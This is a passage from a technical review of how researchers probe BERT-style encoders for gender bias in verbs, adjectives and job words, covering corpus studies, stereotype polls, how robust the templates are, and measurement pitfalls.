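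This finding also matters for occupation tests, many of which have a verb in the template, as in "[MASK] worked as a nurse" or "[MASK] dreams of being a good nurse". If the verb makes male words more likely, it shifts the results for every job towards men, and a researcher may attribute the shift to the jobs. Subtracting a prior helps only if the prompt for the prior has the same verb. Kurita and colleagues' prior prompt, "[MASK] is a [MASK]", meets this condition because their test prompt also uses "is".

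### Job words as nouns and verbs

Some English words name both a job and the action it involves. Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022), in *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*, used six such words (engineer, carpenter, guide, mentor, judge and nurse) to test whether gender is associated with the person or the action. For example, "engineer" is a noun in "She is a talented engineer" and a verb in "She used novel material to engineer the bridge". Each sentence has a counterpart with "he".

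They began with fixed vectors that have a separate entry for each meaning of a word. In both collections, the bias score was higher for the nouns than for the verbs, at 0.39 against 0.26 in one and 0.16 against 0.06 in the other. They found this intuitive, since people stereotype engineers more than people who engineer things.

For BERT, the researchers fed in each complete sentence and averaged the log probabilities of all its tokens. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence had the higher average, minus 50, so zero means no preference. They also tested SenseBERT, a version of BERT trained to recognize broad classes of meaning.

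| Model | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.4 | 12.9 |
| SenseBERT-base | 14.1 | −3.7 |
| BERT-large | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| SenseBERT-large | 3.1 | −15.4 |

BERT-base doesn't follow the pattern of the fixed vectors. It chose the stereotypical sentence for 60% of the noun pairs and 63% of the verb pairs. BERT-large had little preference for either. For the verb pairs, SenseBERT favored the sentence that goes against the stereotype, strongly in the large version. The test used six words, and the direction of the effect differs among the four models, so these results can't settle whether encoders treat actions as less gendered than jobs.

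The noun and verb scores aren't fully comparable either. The noun sentences contain a flattering or an unflattering adjective, and Zhou and colleagues count "He is a talented engineer" and "She is a clumsy engineer" as the stereotypical ones. A model that always gave "he" the higher probability would match the stereotype with "talented" and contradict it with "clumsy", so its preference for "he" would largely cancel out in the score. Verb sentences such as "He used novel material to engineer the bridge" have no such adjective, so the same preference would count as stereotypical for five of the six words. That alone might explain why BERT-base scored higher on the verbs.

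The noun "nurse" names a job that both men and women do, but "to nurse" a baby often means to breastfeed it. One test sentence reads "She made milk herself to nurse the crying baby", and the alternative uses "he" and "himself". A higher score for the "she" version would reflect biology, but BERT-base scored the "he" version higher.

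## Gendered words in text corpora and in human judgement

Researchers can judge whether a gendered fill is stereotyped by comparing it with the words writers use about men and women, or with the qualities people say men and women have. The two standards agree less than one might expect, and neither covers every word a lexical probe returns.

### Men and women in 3.5 million books

*Unsupervised Discovery of Gendered Language through Latent-Variable Modeling* (Hoyle, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues, 2019) provides the most detailed evidence about what people write. It uses a collection of 3.5 million digitized books, or 11 billion words, in which a parser had already analyzed the grammar. In "The brave queen defeated the duke", a parser attaches "brave" to "queen" and marks "queen" as the subject of "defeated" and "duke" as its object. A method that only counts nearby words would also link "brave"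 to "duke".

The researchers looked at 22 pairs of nouns, such as "mother" and "father" or "waitress" and "waiter", along with "she" and "he". They collected about 37 million noun-adjective pairs, 41 million subject-verb pairs and 14 million verb-object pairs. Male nouns occurred 63 million times, including 40 million uses of "man", and female nouns occurred 30 million times. Writers also use "man" to mean human beings in general, so some of the words identified as male, such as "rational" and "godlike", may partly describe humanity.

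A plain count would confuse gender with other properties of the noun. "Royal" is common beside "queen", but presumably also beside "king". To separate these influences, Hoyle and colleagues fitted a model in which the probability of a word beside a noun, for a given sentiment, is proportional to

exp( background + pair + gender + number )

The background term reflects how common the word is overall. The other three terms adjust for the pair the noun belongs to (such as king/queen), its gender, and whether it is singular or plural. "Royal" would get a high adjustment for the king/queen pair and little or none for gender. A gender adjustment of 0.7 would roughly double a word's weight, because e^0.7 is about 2.

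The researchers wanted separate lists of favourable and unfavourable words, but the books have no sentiment labels. The model therefore treats sentiment as a hidden variable with three values (positive, negative and neutral) and adds up the possibilities:

P(word, noun) = Σ P(word | sentiment, noun) × P(sentiment | noun) × P(noun)

During fitting, one penalty keeps each word's sentiment close to its rating in a sentiment dictionary, and another pushes weak adjustments to zero. Without the sentiments, the penalties and the adjustments for pair and number, the model would rank words in the same order as pointwise mutual information, the measure that Stańczak and colleagues applied to politicians' names.

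These are some of the words with the largest gender adjustments. The verbs are ones that have the man or woman as their subject.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Positive adjectives | beautiful, lovely, chaste, fertile | faithful, responsible, brave, rational |
| Negative adjectives | ugly, hysterical, unmarried, sullen | unjust, violent, brutal, stupid |
| Positive verbs | smile, marry, dance, giggle | succeed, protect, win, rescue |
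| Negative verbs | weep, scream, gossip, scold | fight, kill, threaten, cheat |

Hoyle and colleagues sorted the 200 most gendered adjectives for each gender and sentiment into 13 classes of meaning. Positive adjectives for women were significantly more often about the body than those for men, and women's adjectives were also more often about feelings. The Spanish adjective studies used five of the same classes. Body words leaned female there too, but words for feelings were balanced in most of the encoders. The link between women and appearance is therefore present in both English books and Spanish encoders, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of the prompts.

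Hoyle and colleagues found fewer significant differences for verbs than for adjectives, and none when the man or woman was the object of the verb. When the man or woman was the subject, the main result was that women's verbs were more often about the body, a class that would include "smile", "weep" and "faint". The contrast between men who fight and women who gossip comes from reading the ranked lists, which also contain some errors. The adjectives "compassionate" and "brazen" appear among the verbs, and one of the two examples the researchers give of positive verbs for men is "gallant".

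Overall sentiment hardly differed. Men's adjectives were more often neutral, but neither gender got significantly more positive or negative words.

Two things make it hard to compare these lists with an encoder's fills. First, the lists rank words by how distinctive they are of one gender, so the old-fashioned "beauteous" gets a higher value than "beautiful", while an encoder's top five fills tend to be common words. The two could look different even if the encoder had learned the books perfectly. A fair comparison would rank the encoder's words by the ratio of their probabilities after male and female subjects. Second, the grammar differs. Most adjective prompts in occupational settings have the form "She is a brilliant teacher", where the adjective modifies "teacher". That isn't one of the gendered nouns, so the book study wouldn't count "brilliant" as a description of a woman.

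### Parts of speech in word embeddings

A lexical probe that treats verbs as signs of agency assumes that the choice of verb is related to gender. Word class itself may be too. In *Gender Bias in Word Embeddings*, Caliskan, Ajay and colleagues (2022) expected more verbs to be associated with men, because people see men as active, and more adjectives and adverbs with women, because writers treat women as the exception that needs describing.

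They tested this on two sets of word embeddings (fixed word vectors), GloVe and fastText, both trained on web text. Their gender score for a word w is

score(w) = (mean similarity to eight female words − mean similarity to eight male words) / standard deviation over all 16

The female words include "she", "woman" and "daughter", and the male words are their counterparts. Caliskan and colleagues then listed the most frequent words that leaned towards each gender and counted how many belonged to each part of speech. Each cell gives the number of female-leaning words, then the number of male-leaning words.

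| | GloVe, 1,000 words per gender | GloVe, 10,000 | fastText, 1,000 | fastText, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 113 / 66 | 857 / 495 | 63 / 46 | 570 / 524 |
| Adverbs | 16 / 5 | 133 / 45 | 10 / 6 | 55 / 69 |
| Verbs | 53 / 66 | 769 / 594 | 63 / 54 | 482 / 613 |

Adjectives lean female in every column, although the gap nearly closes in the longest fastText list. Adverbs lean female in GloVe, but in fastText the lean disappears and then reverses as the list grows. Verbs lean male in the short GloVe list and female in the long one, and fastText shows the opposite pattern.

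Of the 1,000 top male words in GloVe, 768 are nouns and 66 are verbs, so the paper's abstract is wrong to describe them as "typically verbs". Whether more verbs are associated with men than with women depends on the choice of embeddings and cutoff. This evidence is too weak to establish that verbs lean male in general, whatever explains the male lean reported in newer language models.

The words' meanings fit the agency stereotype a little better. Caliskan and colleagues compared the gender scores of almost 20,000 words with people's ratings of how much control or dominance each word conveys. Words that leaned more female tended to have lower dominance ratings, but the correlation was only −0.20 in GloVe and −0.07 in fastText. A cluster of words about beauty and appearance also stood out among the female words, as in the books.

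Gender scores from embeddings also depend partly on word frequency. Of the 1,000 most frequent words in GloVe, 77% lean male, which Caliskan and colleagues take as evidence that men are the default subject of online text. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022) randomly shuffled all the words of the English Wikipedia and trained GloVe and word2vec embeddings on the result. Shuffling destroys every real association, yet frequent words still leaned male. This is probably because the vectors partly encode word frequency, and "he" occurs 11.8 million times in Wikipedia while "she" occurs 3.5 million times. Some unknown share of the 77% is therefore an artefact. Comparisons of word classes could also be distorted, since a class with more frequent words would seem more male. Valentini and colleagues found no clear dependence on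 frequency when they used pointwise mutual information, which is a reason to trust the book study's method more than the embeddings.

### What people believe about men and women

Text corpora can show that a fill matches common usage, but only people can tell us whether it also matches a belief. Hoyle and colleagues checked their adjectives against ratings from psychology. For 63 adjectives that an earlier study had labelled as typical of men or women, the rank correlation between the book data and the labels was 0.59. For 300 adjectives with graded ratings, it was only 0.33. When the researchers reduced those ratings to male or female, the book data matched them for 64% of the words, while guessing would match about half. A corpus is therefore a poor substitute for asking people, at least for individual adjectives.

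Psychologists usually group such traits under communion ("compassionate", "warm") and agency ("ambitious", "assertive"). Many researchers treat competence ("intelligent", "creative") as part of agency. In *Gender Stereotypes Have Changed*, Eagly, Nater and colleagues (2019) measured competence separately, and their results support keeping it separate.

Sixteen nationally representative US opinion polls from 1946 to 2018, with 30,093 respondents in total, asked whether a trait was more true of women, more true of men or equally true of both. Among respondents who saw a difference, 54% considered women the more communal sex in 1946, 83% did in 1989 and 97% did in 2018. For agency, an average of 32% chose women and about two-thirds chose men, with no significant trend. The share who considered women more intelligent rose from 34% of those who saw a difference in 1946 to 65% in 2018. The share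 of all respondents who considered the sexes equally competent overall rose from 25% in 1946 to 70% in 2018.

The rise in communion is less certain than it appears from the figures. The 1946 poll asked about politeness, unselfishness and handling people well, and the 2018 poll about affection, compassion, sensitivity and emotion, so part of the increase may come from the change in questions. The trend also lost statistical significance when Eagly and colleagues controlled for the switch from face-to-face interviews to telephone and online polls. Current opinion is much clearer, because men and women, graduates and non-graduates, and older and younger people all gave similar answers about which sex is more communal and which is more agentic.

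In lexical probes, a male lean for "ambitious" or "decisive" therefore matches a current belief, as does a female lean for "compassionate". But the male lean for "intelligent" that Stańczak and colleagues found in some English models fits American opinion in 1946 better than it fits opinion now. An analyst who classes "intelligent" as an agency word would count that lean as a present-day stereotype.

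The polls also have a large gap, since none of the 40 traits that Eagly and colleagues classified concerns appearance. Words about the body produced the most consistent result in the Spanish encoders and a clear one in the books, but the usual scheme for describing gender stereotypes has no category for them. GEST doesn't have this gap because gender experts drew up its list of stereotypes, but their list doesn't measure how many people hold each belief.

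### Lasting qualities and single events

Agency and communion classify words by meaning, but the part of speech also affects how much a description implies about a person. In *The Cognitive Functions of Linguistic Categories in Describing Persons*, Semin and Fiedler (1988) arranged the words people use about one another in four levels, from concrete to abstract, a scheme later known as the linguistic category model.

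| Level | Examples | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive action verb | visit, phone, kiss | One activity with a fixed physical feature |
| Interpretive action verb | help, cheat, threaten | A class of actions that may share no physical feature |
| State verb | like, envy, trust | A mental or emotional state |
| Adjective | successful, patient, reliable | A quality of the person |

Kissing always involves the mouth and phoning always involves a phone. But someone can help by lending money or by keeping quiet, so calling an action "help" involves interpreting it.

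Semin and Fiedler had 80 students rate 72 words in minimal sentences such as "S visits someone" and "S is successful". The students judged how much each sentence revealed about the person, how lasting a quality it expressed, how far an observer could verify it, how likely it was to cause disagreement and how much it revealed about a specific situation. Adjectives scored highest for revealing something lasting about the person and lowest for describing the situation, while descriptive verbs showed the reverse pattern. The ratings alone correctly classified 61 of the 72 words by level, and 39 of 40 in a second study with more typical words.

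This supports Parra's decision to use adjectives for a person's qualities and verbs for what the person does. If an encoder scores "brilliant" higher after "he", it associates men with a quality. "Led" reports an event, so a higher score for it after "he" may show only that the encoder has learned who tends to be in charge of meetings.

Semin and Fiedler's scheme doesn't cover adverbs. "She confidently led the meeting" might describe how she acted on one occasion or a lasting trait, and the scheme has no rule for deciding which. Semin and Fiedler also tested only words about interactions between people, so applying their levels to "wrote" or "edited" extends their work.

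This research also raises the question of whether a model is more likely to use lasting descriptions for one gender, which lexical probes leave untested. A writer can describe the same behaviour concretely ("she helped a colleague") or abstractly ("she is helpful"), and the choice affects how permanent the quality seems. The usual prompts can't test for this preference because each blank fits only a verb or only an adjective. "She is [MASK]" would be a better start, since both "helpful" and "helping" fit.

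### Reading "led", "successful" and "attended"

The six-encoder study found a male lean for "led" or "leads" in BERT and RoBERTa. Either word is fairly safe to read as agentic in "He [MASK] the meeting". Eagly and colleagues cite research in which people attribute agency to those in leadership roles, and the object rules out other senses, such as the one in "led a quiet life". The verb is probably interpretive, since leading a meeting involves no fixed physical act, but it still describes a single occasion. The further claim that the encoder represents men as natural leaders is the analyst's inference.

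In the books, neither "lead" nor "attend" is among the 25 most distinctive verbs for male or female subjects under any of the three sentiments, although "succeed" and "win" are on the male list. The published lists therefore can't confirm the encoders' result, but they don't contradict it, because a verb outside the top 25 can still lean towards one gender.

"Successful" leaned male in BERT and DistilBERT. Semin and Fiedler used it as a test adjective, which gives direct evidence that readers take it as describing the person. It is less clear whether the word expresses agency, and it is on none of Eagly and colleagues' trait lists. An analyst could argue for including it because agency involves achieving goals, but success is also an outcome, which can result from a nurse's warmth or a manager's luck. "Successful" may also lean male because more men hold the highly paid posts that writers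 call successful careers.

"Attended" is the weakest of the three. It leaned female in RoBERTa and multilingual DistilBERT, and it resembles "visit", a descriptive verb that reveals little about character. It seems passive only because "led" was the alternative. A prime minister can attend a summit, and a nurse can attend a patient by caring for them, so the verb could count as agentic, communal or neither depending on its object, which a fixed word list would miss.

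Researchers could replace some of this guesswork with data by reusing Semin and Fiedler's method. People would rate "S led the meeting" and "S attended the meeting" for agency without knowing the gender of S. The analyst would then no longer have to decide what the fills mean, and the ratings would apply to the sentence the encoder completed.

### Three sources of a gendered fill

Even a fill with a clear meaning can have more than one cause. One possible cause is a real difference between groups. Hoyle and colleagues give the example of "pregnant", which describes women almost exclusively because women bear children.

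Text and human ratings also differ because of what writers choose to mention. In the books, writers call only men "effeminate", although people rate the word as highly feminine. The word marks a departure from what writers expect of men, so they have no reason to apply it to women. Researchers call this reporting bias, meaning that how often something is stated in text doesn't match how often it occurs. An encoder that predicts "effeminate" after "he" has learned English usage correctly. It would be a mistake to read the prediction as a belief that men are effeminate, since the usage reflects an expectation that they are not.

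The third source is social belief, such as the belief that women are more compassionate. Beliefs can affect the other two sources. Eagly and colleagues trace stereotypes to social roles, arguing that people see more women in caring jobs and conclude that women are caring. According to a Society for Personality and Social Psychology account of the findings, such beliefs also help to keep men and women in separate roles. Beliefs can therefore create real differences that appear to confirm them.

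For events that leave a record, it is possible to measure how much each step adds. Take "led", with invented numbers. Suppose minutes show that 6% of the men at a set of meetings led them and 4% of the women did, a ratio of 1.5. In news reports of those meetings, "led" follows men 2 times as often per mention as it follows women. An encoder trained on such reports predicts "led" 2.5 times as often after "he". The total then breaks down as

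1.5 (who led) × 1.33 (what reporters wrote) × 1.25 (what the encoder added) = 2.5

A lexical probe alone gives only the 2.5. Comparing the minutes with the reports isolates the reporting difference, and comparing the reports with the encoder shows whether the encoder's skew is larger than that of its source. Belief isn't a separate factor because it can affect both of the first two, by influencing who gets to lead and whom reporters mention as leading.

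To isolate the effect of writers' beliefs on their word choice, a researcher has to hold the facts constant. One way is to give two groups of writers the same account of a meeting, with a man's name in one version and a woman's in the other, and compare the verbs and adjectives they use to describe that person. Because the events are the same, any consistent difference must come from the writers' beliefs or from conventions about how to write about men and women. Asking the same writers to rate the person's agency would help separate the two, because a convention could change the wording without changing the ratings.

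Words used more often for one gender but stereotypically associated with the other can help show whether an encoder follows usage or stereotype. If the encoder scores "effeminate" much higher after "he" than after "she", it follows usage. Researchers could find more such words by comparing the book scores with the trait ratings, then run the probe only on words where the two point in opposite directions. A probe can't separate usage from stereotype on words like "beautiful", where the two probably match.

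The books span many years, so a researcher could also train encoders on different decades and check whether "intelligent" becomes more associated with women while "ambitious" stays associated with men, as in the polls. That would show which period's opinions an encoder resembles. It wouldn't show that changes in belief caused any shift, because women's education and employment changed over the same decades.

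Minutes and payrolls can help estimate the first term of the calculation for "led" and "promoted", but for most adjectives that term is unknown. The experiment with identical accounts is the best way to find out whether writers would use a word equally for men and women who behaved the same.

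## Whether results survive a change of wording, word list or model

Breaking down a ratio like the 2.5 for "led" is worthwhile only if another prompt would give roughly the same ratio. No published experiment appears to have tested this for a lexical probe by rewording the prompts and comparing the words the model fills in. The nearest evidence comes from tests that name a trait or a job and have the model predict the gender. The occupation tests are less direct evidence than the trait tests, which share their vocabulary with lexical probes.

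### Rewording sentences about traits

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) applied Kurita and colleagues' corrected score to RoBERTa-base, using sentences of the form "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", where the target is a word such as "he" or "she" and the attribute is a character trait. They wrote four rewordings, had a small group of language researchers review them, and counted how many traits leaned male in each version.

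| Wording | Positive traits that lean male | Negative traits that lean male |
|---|---|---|
| is | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| was | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| can be described as | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of the four rewordings | 52.5% | 55.3% |

The averages imply that the other two rewordings, "tends to be" and "is prone to being", had about 69% and 74% between them. "Prone to" usually introduces something bad, so that version changes the meaning a little. But replacing "is" with "was" hardly changes the description of a person, and it still tripled the share of traits that lean male.

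The two columns rise and fall together and are never more than five points apart. As in Kurita and colleagues' trait results, a general preference for one gender probably remained after the correction, and the rewordings mostly changed that preference. Counting the traits on either side of zero exaggerates such a shift. Suppose five traits score −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so that two of them lean male. A wording that adds 0.25 to every score makes four of them lean male without changing their order. Seshadri and colleagues published the percentages but not the order of the traits, so their result is strong evidence against trusting the level of the score but doesn't show whether the ranking changed.

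They also fine-tuned RoBERTa to judge whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative feeling, and wrote 40 rewordings of seven templates about emotions. Thirteen rewordings changed the gender result. Nine removed a significant difference, three introduced one and one reversed it. The direction of the difference was more stable than this may suggest, since the model still scored sentences about men significantly more positively in 28 of the 40 rewordings.

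Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, found a larger effect of wording in BERT-large. They tested adjectives for nine dimensions of character and personality with 94 pairs of male and female words. Two of their six templates state the trait plainly, as in "my mother is cautious". The other four include the word "personality", partly to make clear that a word like "clean" refers to character instead of hygiene.

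For empathy, the plain templates gave a male lean of 2.49 and the "personality" templates gave 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, the adjectives raised the probability of male words by a factor 12 times as large as for female words in the plain templates, and by about the same factor in the others. The other eight dimensions showed the same pattern, with male leans of 1.05 to 2.50 in the plain templates and scores between −0.32 and 0.33 in the "personality" templates. A tester who used only one kind of template would have found either a strong male lean on every dimension or little lean in either direction.

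Shrestha and colleagues propose to deal with this by treating the templates as a random sample from all possible templates. Their statistical model is

score = gender effect + template adjustment + trait-word adjustment + error

They also give more weight to sentences that the encoder finds natural. However, the template adjustment is the same for male and female words, so it allows for a template that raises all scores but assumes that the gender effect is equal in every template, which their own results contradict. If half the templates showed a gap of 2 and the other half showed none, the model would estimate a gap of about 1 and understate the uncertainty. A model that lets the gender effect vary between templates would suit a lexical probe better.

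### Rewording sentences about jobs

Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, altered two occupation tests, including WinoGender. In WinoGender, a system has to work out whether a pronoun refers to a worker named by occupation or to another person. The bias score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which changing "he" to "she" changes the answer. Adding a clause such as "who just returned from the beach" after the mention of the other person raised the score of a system based on SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, from 5.8% to 10.3%. Describing the worker with a clause such as "who was cruel" raised the score of the largest question-answering model tested from 15.4% to 25.5%.

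The second change, adding adjectives, is less neutral than Selvam and colleagues suggest. Their list includes "beautiful", "gentle" and "aggressive", which have gender associations of their own, so some of the change in score may be what a lexical probe tries to measure. When they only replaced words with near-synonyms, no score moved by more than three points, and the five systems stayed in the same order apart from a tie at the bottom. WinoGender has only 240 such pairs, so three points is about seven pairs.

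The other test asks whether "The doctor bought a bagel" implies "The man bought a bagel". The right answer is that it's impossible to tell, and a higher share of such answers means less bias. Making both sentences negative ("did not buy") cut the share from 41.6% to 13.4% in an older model based on ELMo and raised it from 15.3% to 20.0% in RoBERTa-base, which reversed their ranking. (The paper describes the first change as a reduction in bias, but by its own definition it is an increase.)

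Templates also differ from the sentences people write. Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022), in *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, turned Wikipedia's descriptions of 893 professions into prompts like "A silversmith is a person who crafts objects from silver where", and had GPT-2 predict the next word. The average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" was 0.04 to 0.06, depending on model size, compared with 0.14 to 0.18 for templates like "The silversmith said that".

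This doesn't necessarily mean that templates exaggerate bias. Pronouns are less likely in a definition of a job, and when both "he" and "she" are improbable, the gap between their probabilities has to be small. The template "wanted that" has a much smaller gap than "cried because" (0.006 compared with 0.083), even though "he" is twice as probable as "she" in the first and only 1.5 times as probable in the second.

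A more convincing part of the experiment replaced the job in the templates with "person". Between 56% and 77% of the gap remained, so most of it had little to do with the job. The gap also depended on the verb, and part of the verb's effect was specific to the model. "Cried" had the smallest gap of the verbs followed by "because", which agrees with Limisiewicz and colleagues' results for LLaMA. But they found that "slept" favoured "he" much more than "stayed up" did, whereas in GPT-2 "stayed up" had a larger gap than "slept" (0.173 against 0.132).

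### What stays the same

The order of the results seems to survive these changes better than their level does. GEST is the best example, since its 16 stereotypes kept much the same order across templates. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* also reports an average correlation of 0.83 between models, but warns against interpreting the ratio for any single stereotype. GEST had two advantages over a typical lexical probe. It has about 200 sentences for each stereotype, so the quirks of individual sentences largely cancel out, while Parra used ten prompts for each combination of gender and part of speech. GEST's templates also change only the few words around a quotation, which is a milder test than rewriting the statement itself.

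Shrestha and colleagues also reran two earlier studies with their own statistical method and got similar scores. For Bartl and colleagues' study, the score for mostly male jobs was 1.00 (originally 0.99), and the score for mostly female jobs was −0.83 (originally −1.18). The reruns used the original templates, so they are evidence that the results hold when the statistical method changes, but they don't test a change of wording.

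Changing the model can reverse the direction of the gender lean. In the trait test, all nine dimensions leaned male in BERT-large and female in RoBERTa-large. The ranking of the dimensions was again somewhat more stable than their overall lean. In both models, emotional stability ranked as the most male dimension and serenity as one of the two most female. But the rank correlation across all nine was about 0.4, which is too weak to rely on with so few dimensions.

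RoBERTa-large's lean also shows why a test should include unfavourable words. When Shrestha and colleagues added the opposites of the traits and reversed the sign of their scores, the lean almost disappeared for every dimension except resourcefulness. They suggest this is because RoBERTa was trained on news, in which negative descriptions are common. A simpler explanation is that the model's scores leaned towards female words for nearly all the adjectives, good or bad, in which case reversing the sign for half of them would cancel the lean.

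Results also depend on which words are in the list. When Shrestha and colleagues cut their 94 gendered pairs to seven common ones, such as "girl" and "boy", BERT-large's male lean fell from 0.99 to 0.39 for empathy and from 0.71 to 0.11 for extroversion, though no dimension changed direction. Selvam and colleagues drew 100 random samples, each a tenth of a list of 164 occupations. The scores of three of their models overlapped so much that the models' ranking depended on which 16 or so jobs were drawn. Larger samples gave steadier scores. A lexical probe that puts its adjectives before four or five job titles is presumably at least as sensitive to the choice of titles.

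### Three technical sources of error

#### The cut-off

A top-five list can lose a word whose probability hasn't changed. The probabilities below, for the frame "[He/She] is a [MASK] teacher", are invented.

| Fill | After "he" | Rank | After "she" | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| great | 0.10 | 2 | 0.10 | 2 |
| former | 0.08 | 3 | 0.08 | 3 |
| young | 0.05 | 4 | 0.05 | 4 |
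| confident | 0.03 | 5 | 0.03 | 6 |
| beautiful | 0.01 | 7 | 0.04 | 5 |

"Confident" is equally probable after both pronouns, but it appears only in the male list because "beautiful" pushes it down to sixth place in the female one. An analyst who compared only the lists might therefore report that the model associates confidence with male teachers, when the only gender difference among these words concerns appearance. The cut-off can also hide a difference, because a word with a probability of 0.20 after "he" and 0.05 after "she" could be in both lists. Testers can avoid both errors by looking up the probability of every word in either list after both pronouns.

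#### Split words

BERT's tokenizer separates hyphens, so "self-confident" takes at least three tokens and cannot fill a one-token gap. The same is true of "hard-working" and "level-headed", which would be natural words for a test of agency. If a model preferred "self-confident" for men and "shy" for women, the probe would detect only the preference for "shy".

A tester can score a word that the encoder splits into pieces by giving it a gap for each piece, but the result then depends on how the pieces' probabilities are combined. Suppose a word has two pieces with a probability of 0.1 each. Multiplying the probabilities, as Shrestha and colleagues do for split gender words, gives 0.01, while averaging their logarithms, as *Multilingual LAMA* does, corresponds to 0.1. A whole word with a probability of 0.05 would therefore appear more likely than the split word under the first method and less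 likely under the second. The choice matters less when the tester compares the same word after "he" and "she", because both methods always put the two scores in the same order. Averaging still shrinks the difference, turning a ratio of 4 into a ratio of 2 for a two-piece word.

#### Word frequency

Valentini and colleagues showed, by shuffling Wikipedia, that word frequency can distort gender scores from embeddings. In a hypothetical case, the common word "big" has a similarity of 0.40 to male words and 0.35 to female ones, while the rarer "bulky" has 0.10 and 0.12. "Big" would score as male and "bulky" as female, although they mean nearly the same thing and the difference may come from frequency alone.

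Masked prediction should largely avoid this error. In shuffled text, the words around a gap don't help predict the missing word, so the best an encoder can do is predict each word in proportion to its overall frequency. "Big" would be much more probable than "bulky", but each would be as probable after "he" as after "she", so the ratio for both would be 1. This assumes a well-trained model, and nobody seems to have run the experiment on an encoder.

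Word frequency still affects lexical probes in other ways. The ratios for rare words are less reliable because the encoder's training data contains few examples of them. "She" is also less common than "he" in most text, so the model has had less training in predicting what follows it. The error that Valentini and colleagues found could still affect studies that measure gender from an encoder's vectors instead of its predictions.

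### Whether the encoder uses the pronoun

Klein and colleagues found that the subject's gender can have little effect on how their Dutch BERT represents a job word. In sentences like "She is a plumber", the job word's vector fell on the side matching the subject's gender in 82.5% of stereotypical sentences and 43.7% of the others. For women in mostly male jobs, it matched in 9% of sentences when the job title had no feminine ending and 83% when it had one.

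The effect of the subject itself is easier to see if we rearrange the results for titles without a feminine ending to show how often the job word fell on the female side.

| Job | Subject is a woman | Subject is a man |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly female | 60% | 60% |
| Mostly male | 9% | 7% |

The job determined the result, and the subject's gender made almost no difference. Accuracy was high for stereotypical sentences mostly because the subject's gender happened to match the job's stereotype. The vectors may have shifted without crossing the boundary, but this count would not show that.

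Gender can influence a masked adjective more easily than the job word, because the encoder can use "she" directly when it fills the gap. The Dutch model was also much smaller than the encoders most researchers test. Gender has at least some effect on those encoders, since DisCo's scores fell to almost nothing when the names were sorted into random groups.

When a probe finds little difference, as with BERT's adjectives in Parra's study, a tester could check whether the encoder used the pronoun by adding a second gap with an obvious answer, as in "She is a talented plumber and loves [MASK] job". If the model doesn't clearly prefer "her" to "his", the frame can't be used to test adjectives. *GRUFF* (2026) runs a harder version of this check in German on four encoders, including multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa. It introduces a person with one set of pronouns, adds up to five distracting sentences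 about someone of a different gender, and checks whether the model still uses the right pronoun.

### Encoders released since late 2024

There don't appear to be any published lexical probes of ModernBERT, EuroBERT or mmBERT, the best-known recent encoders. In November 2025, Hossain and colleagues were still testing BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT.

The closest evidence comes from *Seq vs Seq* (2025), though its experiment did not test verbs, adverbs or adjectives. The paper introduced the Ettin encoders, which are trained much like ModernBERT and are each paired with a text generator trained on the same data. The researchers masked the pronouns in WinoGender sentences, half of which call for a stereotypically male pronoun and half for a female one. Both kinds of model favoured male pronouns, but the encoders predicted neutral ones such as "they" much more often than the generators did.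 Female pronouns became more common in larger models, though less steadily in the encoders. The male default therefore persists in at least one recent model family, and a test that compares only "he" and "she" would miss much of what these encoders predict.

Older findings may not hold for the Ettin models, because their training text is so different from BERT's. Books and Wikipedia, BERT's two sources, made up less than 1% of the 1.7 trillion tokens in Ettin's main training stage, while web pages made up 70% and computer code 15%. Books made up 14% of the short final stage. If BERT's association of women with beauty came largely from novels, it could be weaker in the Ettin models, or they could have learned the same association from web pages.

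The new models would also allow better versions of earlier comparisons. *EuroBERT* (2025) comes in three sizes, from 210 million to 2.1 billion parameters, so a tester could study the effect of size within one multilingual family. *mmBERT* (2025) reports that its base model scores 74.5 on an Arabic reasoning test, against 66.8 for the smallest EuroBERT. A tester could also use ModernBERT and mmBERT to repeat Parra's comparison of English and multilingual encoders, after checking that both restore ordinary English words equally well.

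## Whether the probes predict how a system built on an encoder behaves

A lexical probe measures how an encoder fills in blanks, which users of most encoder-based systems never see. Even if the probe gave the same result with every wording, it would help to judge a classifier built on the encoder only if the encoder's fills predicted the classifier's decisions. The evidence so far suggests that they usually don't, although no published study appears to have checked this with a probe made specifically for verbs, adverbs or adjectives.

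### From a hidden word to a decision

Engineers build a classifier in two stages, and either stage can introduce bias (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*). In pretraining, the encoder learns to restore hidden words. In fine-tuning, engineers replace the layer that predicts those words with a new output layer and train the system on labelled examples of the task. To sort biographies by profession, for instance, the new layer usually converts the encoder's vector for a marker at the start of the text into a probability for each profession. Fine-tuning normally adjusts the encoder as well as the new layer.

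Suppose a pretrained encoder associates women with nursing, and engineers fine-tune it to classify biographies as those of surgeons or nurses. The association disappears if the system learns from the examples to rely on other clues, such as the names of operations. It survives if "she" still makes the encoder represent a surgeon's biography more like a nurse's and the new classification layer doesn't correct for this. Even an encoder that started without the association may learn it during fine-tuning if 90% of the nurses in the examples are women, because "she" is then a useful clue for "nurse".

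*Debiasing isn't enough!* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2022) points out that labels can also add bias. Neither "A nurse is walking" nor "A woman is walking" expresses a stereotype, but a training example that labels the second sentence as following from the first teaches the system that nurses are women.

### Changing the encoder and testing the task

Webster and colleagues, who introduced DisCo, also tried to weaken the gender associations in BERT-large and ALBERT-large. DisCo measures gender differences in the words a model uses to fill blanks, so the experiment shows whether later decisions also change when those words change.

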